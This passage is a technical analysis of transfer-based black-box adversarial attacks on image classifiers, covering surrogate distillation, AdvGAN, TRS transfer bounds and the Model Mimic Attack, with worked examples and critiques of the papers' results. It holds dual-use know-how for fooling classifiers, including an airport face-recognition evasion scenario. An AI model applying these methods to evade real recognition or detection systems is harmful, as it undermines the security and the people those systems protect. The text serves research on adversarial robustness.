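For example, suppose a two-class target gives the correct class a probability of 90%, which is a loss of about 0.1. The target makes an error once that probability falls below 50%, a loss of 0.69, so the attack has to raise the loss by about 0.6. If the target's gradient has norm 2 and ε is 0.5, a white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, which is enough. With an alignment of 0.2, the surrogate attack raises the loss by only 0.2, and the target still gives the correct class a probability of about 74%. To raise the loss by 0.6, the surrogate attack needs a perturbation of size 1.5,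 which is five times the 0.3 that the white-box attack needs and well over the bound of 0.5.

An alignment of 0.2 is still much better than chance, since two random directions in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit typically have a cosine of about ±0.04 (1/√784). A surrogate attack can therefore be several times as effective as random noise and still fail.

Under an L-infinity bound, the surrogate attacker uses only the signs of ĝ, and the rise is

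ΔL ≈ ε · Σᵢ gᵢ · sign(ĝᵢ)

Each pixel raises the target's loss by ε|gᵢ| if the target's gradient g and the surrogate's gradient have the same sign there, and lowers it by the same amount if they don't. A white-box attack raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. If the pixels with matching signs account for a share p of that sum, the surrogate attack achieves 2p − 1 of the white-box rise, which is a fifth when p is 60% and zero when p is 50%.

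In the earlier linear model that separates sevens from threes, a perturbation of 0.1 per pixel lowered the score by 3.92 when every sign was right. If all the weights have the same magnitude, an attacker with 60% of the signs right lowers it by only 0.78. An image that starts at a score of 3 changes class only if the attacker gets about 88% of the signs right.

For a targeted attack, the same reasoning applies to the gap between two scores. When AdvGAN's generator learns to get threes classified as eights, it moves images along the surrogate's ∇s₈ − ∇s₃, which raises the surrogate's score for eight relative to three. This closes the gap on the target only to the extent that the target's ∇s₈ − ∇s₃ points in the same direction.

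### What the formula explains

Attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much they can weaken before they fail. Suppose an attack must produce a rise of 1.0 to succeed on each image, and a white-box attack produces a rise of 5 on one target and 1.5 on another. It succeeds on every image for both. If the surrogate's alignment with each target is 0.5, the rises fall to 2.5 and 0.75, so the surrogate attack succeeds on every image for the first target and on none for the second.

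Although AdvGAN's white-box success rates on models A, B and C are nearly equal, they could therefore fall by very different amounts under static distillation, even if the surrogate was equally aligned with all three. The formula also separates the two possible reasons why model C was the easiest of the three to attack through a surrogate. A matching architecture would give a higher cosine, while a more fragile target would have a larger gradient norm relative to the rise needed to cause an error.

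The cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but the gradient norm in the formula is always the target's. Adversarial training tends to shrink a model's input gradients, so the same alignment produces a smaller rise in loss on a robust target. This could explain why attacks from standard surrogates on robust targets were so weak in Awad and colleagues' tests. But robust surrogates did best against robust targets, which suggests that robust models' gradients are much better aligned with one another than with those of standard models.

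### Testing sensitivity, alignment and stability

Demontis and colleagues identify three quantities that affect transfer. Two of them come from the formula: the norm of the target's input gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is, and the gradient alignment. The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss. To measure it, the attacker trains several surrogates on different samples of data from the same source and computes the loss L that each gives the same perturbed image:

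V = E[L²] − (E[L])²

If ten surrogates, each trained on a different data sample, all have a similarly high loss on the perturbed image, a target trained on yet another sample probably will too. If their losses vary widely, the perturbation may depend on peculiarities of one training set. An attacker can measure this variance without access to the target, but needs that access to measure alignment.

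Demontis and colleagues ran their experiments on two MNIST classes, eights and nines. They trained six kinds of model, including logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and small neural networks, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Regularisation keeps a model simple by penalising large parameters or by similar means. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times with different splits.

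The results support all three parts of the account. Among models with gradients, strongly regularised versions had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack than their weakly regularised counterparts. Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio between the target's errors under surrogate attack and under white-box attack, roughly as the formula predicts. Strongly regularised surrogates also had less variable losses and, on average, produced perturbations that transferred better. This remained true when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. A second test, in which the attacker added features to Android malware to make it look harmless, confirmed the main findings.

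The gradient norm is a fair way to compare sensitivity only between models of the same kind. Weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. One reason is that the norm depends on the scale of a model's scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes their gradients ten times as large, but the same perturbations still change its labels.

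These experiments also provide little evidence about distillation itself, because the surrogates were trained on the dataset's own labels rather than the target's outputs, and the neural networks had only two hidden layers of 50 units. The study shows that alignment matters, but it doesn't measure how much alignment an attacker gains by querying the target.

### Agreement on data does not fix gradients

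Distillation trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs, but two models can give identical outputs on the attacker's images while their gradients are unrelated. A minimal example has two inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The target's score is the first number, x₁, and the surrogate's is the second, x₂. Each model answers "positive" if its score is above zero.

| Input | Target's score | Surrogate's score | Same label? |
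|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| (1, −0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | No |

The models give the same scores and labels on the first two inputs, so soft labels would not reveal any difference. But the target's gradient is (1, 0) and the surrogate's is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. An attacker who moves (1, 1) to (1, −0.5) changes the surrogate's label but not the target's score.

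More queries of the same kind wouldn't help, because the models agree at every point where the two numbers are equal. A single query at the perturbed point (1, −0.5) would expose the difference, and dynamic distillation relies on such queries.

Image datasets leave similar gaps. The corners of MNIST digits are black, so testing the target on ordinary digits doesn't show how it would respond to a bright corner. A surrogate can give those pixels any weights and still agree with the target on digits. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient will use these weights even if the target's weights are the opposite.

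For linear models, it is easy to calculate how much such gaps weaken the attack. Let q be the share of the target's squared gradient norm that lies in the directions along which the attacker's images vary. Suppose the surrogate's gradient matches the target's exactly in those directions, is unrelated to it in all others, and has the same length. The cosine between the two gradients is then about q. If q is 0.2, the attack produces only about a fifth of the white-box rise, even though the surrogate reproduces the target's output on every ordinary image.

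Deep networks are more complicated, but Jagielski and colleagues' experiment on clothing images suggests the same thing, because their models agreed far less often on perturbed images than on ordinary ones. High agreement on ordinary images isn't necessary for transfer either. Zhou and colleagues showed this with a CIFAR-10 surrogate that was inaccurate but still effective for attacks.

### Why students often fail to match their teachers

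The two-point example assumes that the surrogate matches the target on the attacker's images, but distillation often fails to achieve even that. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how closely a student can copy a teacher when both have the same architecture, so that the student could match the teacher perfectly.

On an easy task, a student network distilled from a small teacher agreed with it on over 99% of test images. The teacher had trained on 200 MNIST images, and the student, which had the same architecture, was distilled using several hundred thousand images of handwritten characters. But when the teacher was a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even after 50,000 synthetic images were added to the original training set for distillation.

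Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations for why a student fails to match its teacher. The student may have seen too few images, or the wrong ones, to learn how the teacher behaves on other images. Or training may fail to find parameters that match the teacher even on the images the student has seen.

More varied training images only slightly increased how often the student agreed with the teacher. With a teacher made of five networks, the best of many augmentations gave 86% agreement on test images, against 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops, both at temperature 4. Adding noise or unrelated images lowered agreement. In another experiment, a teacher was trained on half of the CIFAR-100 training set and then distilled on either half. The student distilled on the half the teacher had not seen was less accurate but agreed with the teacher more often. A black-box attacker who lacks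 the target's training images may therefore be at no disadvantage, as long as the attacker's images come from the same source.

The second explanation has stronger support. Stanton and colleagues trained a 20-layer student to match a teacher with the same architecture. The student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a mixture of random parameters and the teacher's final ones. The student still matched poorly when the teacher's parameters made up 25% of the mixture or less, but it reached nearly 100% agreement when they made up 37.5% or more. So a matching solution existed, but training couldn't find it from an ordinary starting point.

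A black-box attacker has no access to the teacher's parameters, so the student has to start from an ordinary initialization. Knowing only the teacher's initial parameters would not help. Students that started from those parameters agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from random ones.

Some of the agreement between a student and its teacher comes from general competence rather than copying. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled students from a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. An attacker who measures only agreement can therefore overestimate how closely the surrogate copies the target.

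*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100% when student and teacher had the same architecture. Unlike Stanton and colleagues, it found that students with higher agreement gained more accuracy from distillation, particularly when data were scarce. Neither paper measured gradient alignment or attacked the teacher through the student, so their results suggest a limit on how closely an attacker's surrogate can match its target, but they don't show how well the surrogate's perturbations will transfer.

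### Shared predictive features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that perturbations transfer even between imperfectly matched models because models trained on similar data learn many of the same predictive patterns. Some of these patterns are visible to people, such as the shape of an ear. Others are faint textures that people don't notice but that help predict the class. A small perturbation can replace a faint texture typical of dogs with one typical of cats, which will mislead every model that relies on that texture.

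The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a new network from scratch using only perturbed images. Each image was altered until an existing network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then given that wrong label. To a person, the dataset looked mislabelled, with dogs called cats. Yet the new network classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the class in real images.

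On this account, a perturbation transfers when the surrogate and target rely on the same patterns. The architectures that learned best from the mislabelled images were also the ones that the original perturbations fooled most often, which supports this explanation. A mismatch in architecture or data then weakens an attack because each model learns a somewhat different selection of the available patterns. Shared patterns would also make gradients align, because strengthening a pattern that both models use changes their scores in the same direction.

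The account doesn't imply that every successful perturbation contains such a pattern. In the two-point example, the surrogate relies on x₂, which predicts the label perfectly on the available data, but the perturbation that exploits this reliance has no effect on the target. An attacker who can see only the surrogate can't tell whether a direction that fools it reflects a pattern the target also uses.

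### What a generator may learn from its surrogate

A generator's loss rewards any perturbation that fools the surrogate, including one that works only because of a quirk of that model. In the two-point example, a generator could learn to subtract 1.5 from x₂ whenever the surrogate's score is positive, which would always fool the surrogate but never the target.

This problem may be worse for generators than for attacks that perturb each image separately. A generator uses the same parameters for all images, so training reinforces any quirk of the surrogate that it can exploit on many of them, and the resulting perturbations may all fail on the target together. But a pattern that works on thousands of images is less likely to depend on the details of the surrogate's boundary around any one of them, which could make a generator's perturbations transfer better.

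AdvGAN's misclassification loss may add a separate weakness. Once an image crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, the loss gives no reward for pushing it further, so the image can end up only just across. Demontis and colleagues instead recommend using the whole permitted perturbation to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer, because such attacks transfer better.

In the earlier numerical example, if the surrogate and target both have gradients of norm 2 and both need a loss increase of 0.6, an attack that stops at the surrogate's boundary uses a perturbation of size 0.3. With an alignment of 0.2, this raises the target's loss by only 0.12, while using the full bound of 0.5 would raise it by 0.2.

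The direct evidence that perturbations overfit to a surrogate comes from attacks that perturb one image at a time. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, compare searching for a perturbation to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and the targets as the test data. They write that attacks remain substantially less effective on targets than on surrogates, and attribute part of the gap to perturbations that sit on narrow peaks of the surrogate's loss.

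A perturbation at a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss can transfer worse than one at a lower but flatter peak. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 5 − 200d² at distance d from the narrow peak and 4 − 20d² at distance d from the flatter one. If the target has the same two peaks but each is shifted by 0.1, the perturbation at the surrogate's narrow peak gives a loss of 3.0 on the target, while the one at the flatter peak gives 3.8.

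Earlier methods looked for flat peaks by averaging gradients at random points around the image. Niu and colleagues found that this also tends to settle on lower peaks, because the random samples point in inconsistent directions. Their method moves each sample in the direction of the previous sample's gradient. They report that it finds high, flat peaks that transfer better.

No one has measured whether AdvGAN's generator overfits in this way. The published black-box results give only one success rate per target, measured after training, so they can't show whether transfer rose at first and then fell as the generator adapted to the surrogate. Recording the success rate on both the surrogate and the target throughout training would show this. Running PGD on the same surrogate would also show how much of the drop in success on the target is due to the generator.

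### Where first-order reasoning fails

The formula assumes that the target's gradient stays the same between the original image and the perturbed one. The possible error depends on the loss's curvature. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of L2 distance, the first-order estimate can be wrong by up to βε²/2. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.5 and β = 4, the error can be as large as 0.5. The surrogate attack's predicted rise in the target's loss was 0.2, so the actual change could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, and a rise of 0.7 would be enough to fool the target.

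Curvature also explains how attacks can transfer between models whose gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. *TRS* (2021), a paper on making groups of models resist transferred attacks, illustrates this with two decision boundaries that run very close together. The boundaries can be pictured as two staircases climbing the same diagonal, with one running horizontally wherever the other runs vertically. The local gradients never align, but any perturbation large enough to cross the diagonal crosses both boundaries. This requires gradients that change abruptly at every step, so it can't happen if both models are smooth.

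The paper turns this idea into upper and lower bounds on the probability P that a targeted attack transfers, which it defines strictly. Both models must classify the original image correctly, and both must give the perturbed image the chosen class. The upper bound is

P ≤ (ξ_S + ξ_T) / [ ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + s_max)/2)) − βε² ]

ξ_S and ξ_T are the average losses of the surrogate and the target on unaltered images, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the chosen class on any unaltered image. B is an upper limit on the norm of both models' gradients, s_max is the highest cosine similarity between their gradients at any input, and β limits how fast either gradient can change. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

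The table shows the calculation with illustrative values: an average loss of 0.05 for each model, ℓ_min = 5, B = 2 and ε = 1.

| β | Upper bound with s_max = 1 | Upper bound with s_max = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | None (denominator negative) | Over 100%, so no information |

Lower alignment and greater smoothness both reduce the bound, and without enough smoothness even gradients at right angles guarantee nothing.

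The square root in the formula is the cosine of half the angle between the two gradients. A perturbation halfway between two perpendicular gradients achieves 71% of the maximum rise on each model. In the two-point example, moving (1, 1) to (−0.5, −0.5) changes both labels. Perturbations that fool both models can therefore exist even when alignment is zero, but an attacker who follows only the surrogate's gradient won't find them.

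The lower bound also assumes that the attack succeeds on the surrogate with probability at least 1 − α:

P ≥ (1 − α) − (η_S + η_T) − [ε(1 + α) + c_S(1 − α)] / (c_T + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_T + ε)] · √(2 − 2s_min)

The two models' error rates are η_S and η_T, and s_min is the lowest cosine between their gradients at any input. For each model and image, d is the lowest loss of any class on the perturbed image minus the chosen class's loss on the original image, and g is the gradient norm. Over all images, c_S is the surrogate's largest value of (d + βε²/2)/g, and c_T is the target's smallest value of (d − βε²/2)/g.

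The constant in this bound need not be positive, although *TRS* interprets the bound as a positive constant minus a penalty that shrinks as alignment improves. If the surrogate is identical to the target, every perturbation that fools one fools the other, and the last term is zero. By the paper's definitions, c_S is at least as large as c_T, so the third term is at least 1 − α (provided that c_T + ε is positive) and cancels the first. The bound is therefore zero or less, even for a perfect surrogate. It indicates which properties favour transfer, but it can't guarantee an attacker any particular success rate.

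The assumptions are also hard to meet. Networks built from ReLU units have gradients that jump at the borders between linear regions, so strictly speaking, no finite β exists for them. The upper bound becomes useless if even one unaltered image resembles the chosen class, because ℓ_min is then close to zero.

The paper's experiments offer indirect support for the role of smoothness. Groups of networks trained with only a penalty on gradient similarity fell to 0% accuracy under PGD on both MNIST (ε = 0.1) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.01). Adding a penalty on large gradients near each image raised accuracy under the same attacks to 93.0% on MNIST and 50.5% on CIFAR-10. But these were white-box attacks on the whole group, and smaller gradients also make each individual network harder to attack.

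Zhang and colleagues replaced the global limit β with the loss's curvature at actual images, which they could measure. They used it to explain why mild adversarial training improves a surrogate and strong adversarial training harms it. As the training perturbations grew, curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, while alignment with the targets declined steadily. Mild training therefore made the loss much smoother and reduced alignment only slightly, whereas stronger training reduced alignment further with almost no additional smoothing. The researchers suspect that alignment falls because the perturbed training images no longer resemble natural ones.

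This partly conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' advice to use strongly regularised surrogates. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for instance, label smoothing made the surrogates smoother but the attacks built on them weaker. But Demontis and colleagues compared only two levels of regularisation for each kind of model, so they could easily have missed an intermediate level at which attacks work best.

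A surrogate attack sometimes beats a white-box one, which the first-order formula rules out because a cosine can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues found such cases in tests of attacks that corrupt a model's training data, and they note that other researchers have seen the same with adversarial examples. A smoother surrogate can lead the attacker to a good perturbation that they would have missed by following the target's own irregular gradient.

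The formula also does not cover models without useful gradients. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gives the same output for tiny changes to most inputs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Yet Demontis and colleagues easily fooled random forests using transferred attacks with an L2 bound. One tree classified a digit as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much harder to fool in the malware test, where the attacker could change only a few features.

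### Can an attacker count on a single input?

Alignment, smoothness and shared features describe averages over many images. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that an average is little use to an attacker who must not fail. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system has one attempt, and even an 80% chance of success may be too low.

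A perturbation transfers only if the original and the perturbed image lie on different sides of one of the target's decision boundaries. Those boundaries depend on the training data, the learning algorithm and the random initial parameters. An attacker might learn the first two but can't know the initial parameters, which matter most in parts of the input space where the training data do little to determine the boundaries.

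To test this, they gave the attacker everything except the random starting parameters. On MNIST, they trained one surrogate and 100 targets with the same architecture and data, and made 100 perturbations for each of 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, they did the same with 100 images:

| Dataset | Average share of targets fooled | Average share that gave the surrogate's wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8% | 2% |
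| CIFAR-10 | 36% | 23% |

Almost no perturbation fooled every target. The surrogate's initial parameters also mattered. When two CIFAR-10 surrogates differed only in those parameters, corresponding perturbations had different outcomes in about 20% of cases. Among pairs where at least one perturbation fooled a target, the outcomes matched in only 27% of untargeted and 14% of targeted cases.

These low rates come partly from the choice of attack. Katzir and Elovici used a method that places each perturbed image very close to the surrogate's boundary, so a slight difference in the target's boundary is enough to make the attack fail. Attacks that push images further past the boundary can transfer much more reliably, as Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show.

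The MNIST results also show that transfer is more predictable than the paper's conclusion suggests. Success rates for different perturbations of the same image had an average standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with 18 points across all images. An attacker who knew the target's architecture and data could train several models, find the images whose perturbations fool most of them, and use only those images.

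That strategy fails if the attacker is wrong about the type of target. Katzir and Elovici tried the MNIST perturbations on 100 random forests. On average, a perturbation fooled 74% of the forests, compared with 8% of the neural networks. But a perturbation's success rate on the networks was a poor guide to its success rate on the forests, with a correlation of 0.24.

The argument is strongest for an attacker who has no access to the target before the attempt, as at the airport. An attacker who distils a surrogate can already query the target, and so can test a perturbed image by submitting it. Each test takes one query, and a failed attempt risks alerting the defender.

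## Can the surrogate be corrected while the attack is being learned?

An attacker who submits a perturbed image to the target learns whether the attack worked, and can use the target's response to correct the surrogate. Static distillation doesn't use this feedback, because it freezes the surrogate before the generator has produced any perturbations. Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested dynamic distillation, which alternates between training the surrogate and training the generator.

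### The dynamic distillation loop

The attacker begins with a surrogate distilled from ordinary images and repeats three steps:

1. Keep the surrogate fixed, and update the generator and the discriminator against it with AdvGAN's usual objective.
2. Query the target with the perturbed images that the updated generator now produces.
3. Keep the generator fixed, and train the surrogate on the target's answers to these images and to the originals.

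The generator and the surrogate both continue from their previous weights, so each round refines them instead of starting over. If p is the target's output, q the surrogate's, and H the cross-entropy between them, the surrogate minimises

E[ H(p(x), q(x)) ] + E[ H(p(x + G(x)), q(x + G(x))) ]

Static distillation uses only the first term. A surrogate that fits both terms well must also predict how much the target's output changes between x and x + G(x). If a perturbation exploits a quirk of the surrogate, the target's output barely changes, and training the surrogate on that output reduces the quirk.

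The earlier two-point example shows how this works. The target's score is x₁ and the surrogate's is x₂, so they agree on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an attacker who moves (1, 1) to (1, −0.5) fools only the surrogate. Querying the target at (1, −0.5) returns a score of 1, where the surrogate predicted −0.5. A linear surrogate w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b that fits all three answers must satisfy

w₁ + w₂ + b = 1

−w₁ − w₂ + b = −1

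w₁ − 0.5w₂ + b = 1

The first two equations give b = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 1. Subtracting the third from the first gives 1.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1. The only linear surrogate that fits all the points is the target itself. The generator's next gradient points along x₁, and a perturbation that lowers x₁ far enough fools both models.

A hard label would have helped less. The label "positive" at (1, −0.5) rules out the old surrogate but still allows 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which gives the right label at all three points. The gradient of this new surrogate has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the target's.

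A surrogate for real images is also harder to correct because it can be wrong in many more directions. The attacker learns from a failed perturbation that one direction doesn't work, but not which direction would. With two inputs, ruling out x₂ leaves only x₁, but with 784 pixels the generator can switch from one useless pattern to another, and the attacker needs more queries to expose each one. However, the attacker only has to correct the directions that the generator produces.

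Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, had already alternated between training a generator and a surrogate in this way to attack malware detectors. In each round, they refitted the surrogate to the labels the target gave to the generator's latest outputs and to ordinary harmless programs. Detection rates fell from over 90% to nearly zero, even for detectors built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients. The surrogate replaced the discriminator, and the generator altered lists of program features, which are much simpler than images.

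### How much of the loss it recovers

Dynamic distillation greatly improved the attack on all five of AdvGAN's target models. The table compares its success rates with those of generators trained on the target's own gradients, and shows how much it reversed the drop in success rate caused by static distillation.

| Target | Success with dynamic distillation | Remaining loss in percentage points | Share of the static loss recovered |
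|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 93.4% | 4.5 | 93% |
| MNIST, model B | 90.1% | 7.0 | 77% |
| MNIST, model C | 94.0% | 4.3 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 78.5% | 16.2 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 81.8% | 17.5 | 80% |

These results help explain why static distillation did so badly. The surrogate had model C's architecture, and with static distillation the attack on C succeeded nearly three times as often as the attack on A. With dynamic distillation, the two rates differed by only 0.6 percentage points. A surrogate with C's architecture could therefore represent what the generator needed to attack A, but it had not learned to do so from ordinary images.

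The tight bound on CIFAR-10 can't explain the poor static results there either, since both schemes used the same bound. Attacks succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time when the surrogate was distilled statically, but about 80% of the time once it had learned from perturbed images.

Some of dynamic distillation's gain may come from extra queries, because it adds newly labelled images in every round. Xiao and colleagues do not compare it with a surrogate trained on the same number of labelled images that were ordinary or randomly perturbed. Papernot and colleagues' surrogates failed to learn from images altered with random noise, which suggests that the choice of queries matters, but their method was different.

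Xiao and colleagues don't report the number of queries for either scheme, although it largely determines whether the attack is practical. Suppose the attacker has 10,000 images and queries the target with every perturbed image in each of ten rounds. That takes 10,000 queries for the originals and 100,000 for the perturbed images, or 110,000 in all. Because each generator targets one class, covering all ten classes takes about a million. If the attacker instead queried the target after every batch of 128 images, a thousand training steps would take 128,000 queries per class.

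### Does the attack still depend on transfer?

AdvGAN's black-box attack still relies on transfer, so Xiao and colleagues' claim that it can attack black-box models "without depending on transferability" is true only in a limited sense. Training uses the target's outputs to update the surrogate, but all of the generator's gradients with respect to the classifier still come from the surrogate. Once training ends, the generator perturbs new images without querying the target, so each attack succeeds only if a perturbation learned on the surrogate also fools the target.

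Dynamic distillation lets the attacker use queries to find where transfer fails, instead of hoping that it succeeds. This is a real advance on static distillation, but a smaller one on Papernot and colleagues' method, which Xiao and colleagues describe as still relying on transferability. Like dynamic distillation, that method queries the target with images altered along the surrogate's gradients, then retrains the surrogate on the answers. But it does so before the attack begins, with small steps meant to produce informative training images. Dynamic distillation uses the attack's own perturbations, so the surrogate becomes most accurate on the kind of image the attacker will later submit.

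Xiao and colleagues report the attack's success only on the target, not on the final surrogate, so their figures don't show directly how much success is still lost in transfer. The remaining losses in the table give a rough estimate, and suggest that transfer still lowers the success rate by several percentage points on MNIST and by more on CIFAR-10.

### The Model Mimic Attack

Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, applied repeated distillation to a single image and proved that, under certain assumptions, it must eventually fool the target. Their method has no generator. To attack an image x, the attacker does the following:

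1. Query the target with x and a few other images, and record the probabilities.
2. Train a surrogate on all the answers so far.
3. Run PGD on the surrogate to find several perturbed versions of x that fool it.
4. Query the target with these perturbed images. Any that receive the same wrong class from both models are successful attacks.
5. Add all the perturbed images and the target's answers to the training set, and return to step 2.

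The theorem concerns perturbed images within an L2 distance δ of x. It assumes the following in every round:

- The surrogate gives every queried image the same label as the target, and each class probability differs by less than ε/4.
- The difference between the two models' outputs has a gradient of norm at most β throughout the region, with the same β for every surrogate.
- PGD finds an adversarial example for the surrogate within the region.

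Under these assumptions, some round N produces an adversarial example that transfers to the target.

The proof uses compactness. In a closed and bounded region of a finite-dimensional space, every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence that converges, so a new adversarial example eventually lies within ε/(4β) of an earlier one. The current surrogate has trained on the earlier point and nearly matches the target there. Since the difference between the two models changes slowly, the surrogate must nearly match the target at the new point too.

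For example, let ε = 0.1 and β = 1, and suppose a new example lies less than 0.025 from an earlier one. At the earlier point, each of the surrogate's probabilities is within 0.025 of the target's. Moving to the new point can widen this difference by at most 0.025, to 0.05. If the surrogate then gives the wrong class 60% and every other class at most 30%, the target gives that wrong class at least 55% and every other class at most 35%, so the attack transfers.

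(Lukyanov and colleagues' own derivation also passes through the original image and arrives at a looser limit of ε, here 0.1. They therefore require ε to be less than half the surrogate's lead between its top two classes.)

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem gives no limit on the number of rounds, but its argument implies one if the surrogate always has a large enough lead. Any new example within ε/(4β) of an earlier one transfers, so the failures must all be at least that far apart, and only a limited number of such points fit in the region. With δ = 0.5 and a spacing of 0.025, an image with one pixel value would allow at most 41 failures. For d pixel values, the standard bound is (1 + 2 × 0.5/0.025)^d = 41^d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the limit has almost 5,000 digits. The proof shows that the attack cannot keep failing in new places forever, but not whether it will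 succeed in a practical number of queries.

Another problem is that the attacker must choose the tolerance ε before training the surrogates, but the proof requires ε to be less than half the surrogate's lead at the final adversarial example. That lead is unknown until the attack ends, and the round in which it ends depends on ε. An example just past the surrogate's boundary could have a lead of almost zero, so any ε chosen beforehand could be too large. Requiring every adversarial example to have a lead of at least, say, 30 percentage points would solve this, since ε = 0.1 would then always work.

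This repair makes the third assumption stronger. Suppose the target gives every image in the region its correct class. As the queried points fill the region, a surrogate that meets the first two assumptions must match the target more and more closely, until it has no adversarial example with a 30-point lead and the third assumption fails. So assuming that every surrogate has such an example implies that the target has one too, and the theorem can't guarantee an attack on a target that is robust within the region.

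The other two assumptions are also hard to satisfy. Stanton and colleagues found that distilled networks often failed to match their teachers even on the images they had trained on. A surrogate with only a few dozen training images can probably fit them much more closely, but the theorem requires this fit in every round of the attack. Ordinary training also doesn't keep β the same for every surrogate. If the target's outputs differ sharply between two nearby points, a surrogate that fits both must change just as sharply.

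The experiments use an L-infinity bound instead of the theorem's L2 distance, but the compactness argument works for either. The restriction to soft labels matters more, because with hard labels the attacker can't check how closely the surrogate's probabilities match the target's. Lukyanov and colleagues say the theorem would need significant changes for hard labels.

### Queries and successes

On CIFAR-10, the Model Mimic Attack needed an average of 32.8 queries to find its first adversarial example for a ResNet-50 target when the surrogate was a small convolutional network, and 530 when the surrogate was a ResNet-18. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It needed 368 queries. The small network therefore appears to have cut the number of queries by a factor of 11, while ResNet-18 was worse than having no surrogate.

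The simplest surrogate did best, possibly because a larger one has more parameters to determine from the same few answers. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, the average rose to 4,160 queries. The small network began with ten other images, and each round added ten perturbed ones. Attacks that began with five and added five never succeeded.

Several features of the comparison make these figures hard to interpret. The Model Mimic Attack had a perturbation bound of 0.05, whereas NES, another attack without a surrogate, had a bound of 0.1 on both datasets, as did Square Attack on CIFAR-100. A looser bound should make an attack easier, so this difference can't explain the Model Mimic Attack's low count.

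A more serious problem is that Lukyanov and colleagues average query counts over successful attacks only. Suppose an attack fools the target on half of the images after 33 queries each and stops after 1,000 queries on each of the rest. Its average is 33 over the successes but 516.5 over all images. The paper doesn't report how many images the attack failed on, so the average over all images could be much higher than 32.8.

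The query totals also seem to exclude the labels for the starting images. The ResNet-18 surrogate began with 600 labelled images, yet the average total is 530 queries. An attacker could reuse these labels for many target images, which would add few queries per image, but someone attacking a single image would need all 600 labels for that image alone.

A further experiment raises doubts about whether repeated correction helped at all. Lukyanov and colleagues fixed the budget at 200 queries, used some of them to correct the surrogate, and spent the rest on testing perturbed images. Each round of correction took ten queries:

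| Rounds | Queries spent on correction | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 | Queries per success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 66% | 84% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 67% | 85% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 68% | 85% | 4.4 |
| 15 | 150 | 67% | 86% | 9.1 |
| 17 | 170 | 68% | 85% | 14.6 |
| 18 | 180 | 74% | 88% | 20.4 |
| 19 | 190 | 72% | 90% | 38.4 |

The success rate hardly changed over 17 rounds, though it should have risen steadily if the corrections were making the surrogate a better guide to the target. The small increase at the end is based on an average of only 7 to 18 perturbed images per run, so it could be chance. Stopping after one round was the most efficient way to find adversarial examples.

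Surprisingly, a network trained on ten or so answers produced perturbations that fooled a ResNet-50 two thirds of the time. The excluded failures may explain some of this, and the targets were only 82% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100. Perhaps almost any coarse pattern of this size would have fooled them on many images. Testing perturbations from an untrained network would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

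### Searching for each perturbation directly

The alternative is to compute each perturbation from the target's answers. NES, for example, estimates the target's gradient at every step from small random shifts of the image, much as Truong and colleagues did to train their generator. Such an attack doesn't depend on transfer, because the attacker has already seen the target misclassify the final image, but it needs new queries for every image.

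For a given number of random directions, gradient estimates are less accurate on larger images. With m directions and n pixel values, the estimate has a cosine of roughly √(m/n) with the true gradient. With 50 directions, that is 0.25 for an MNIST digit and 0.018 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. To match a surrogate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.2, an attacker would need about 31 directions for the digit and 6,000 for the colour image. NES uses two queries per direction, so even a poorly aligned surrogate can save an attacker thousands of queries on a large image.

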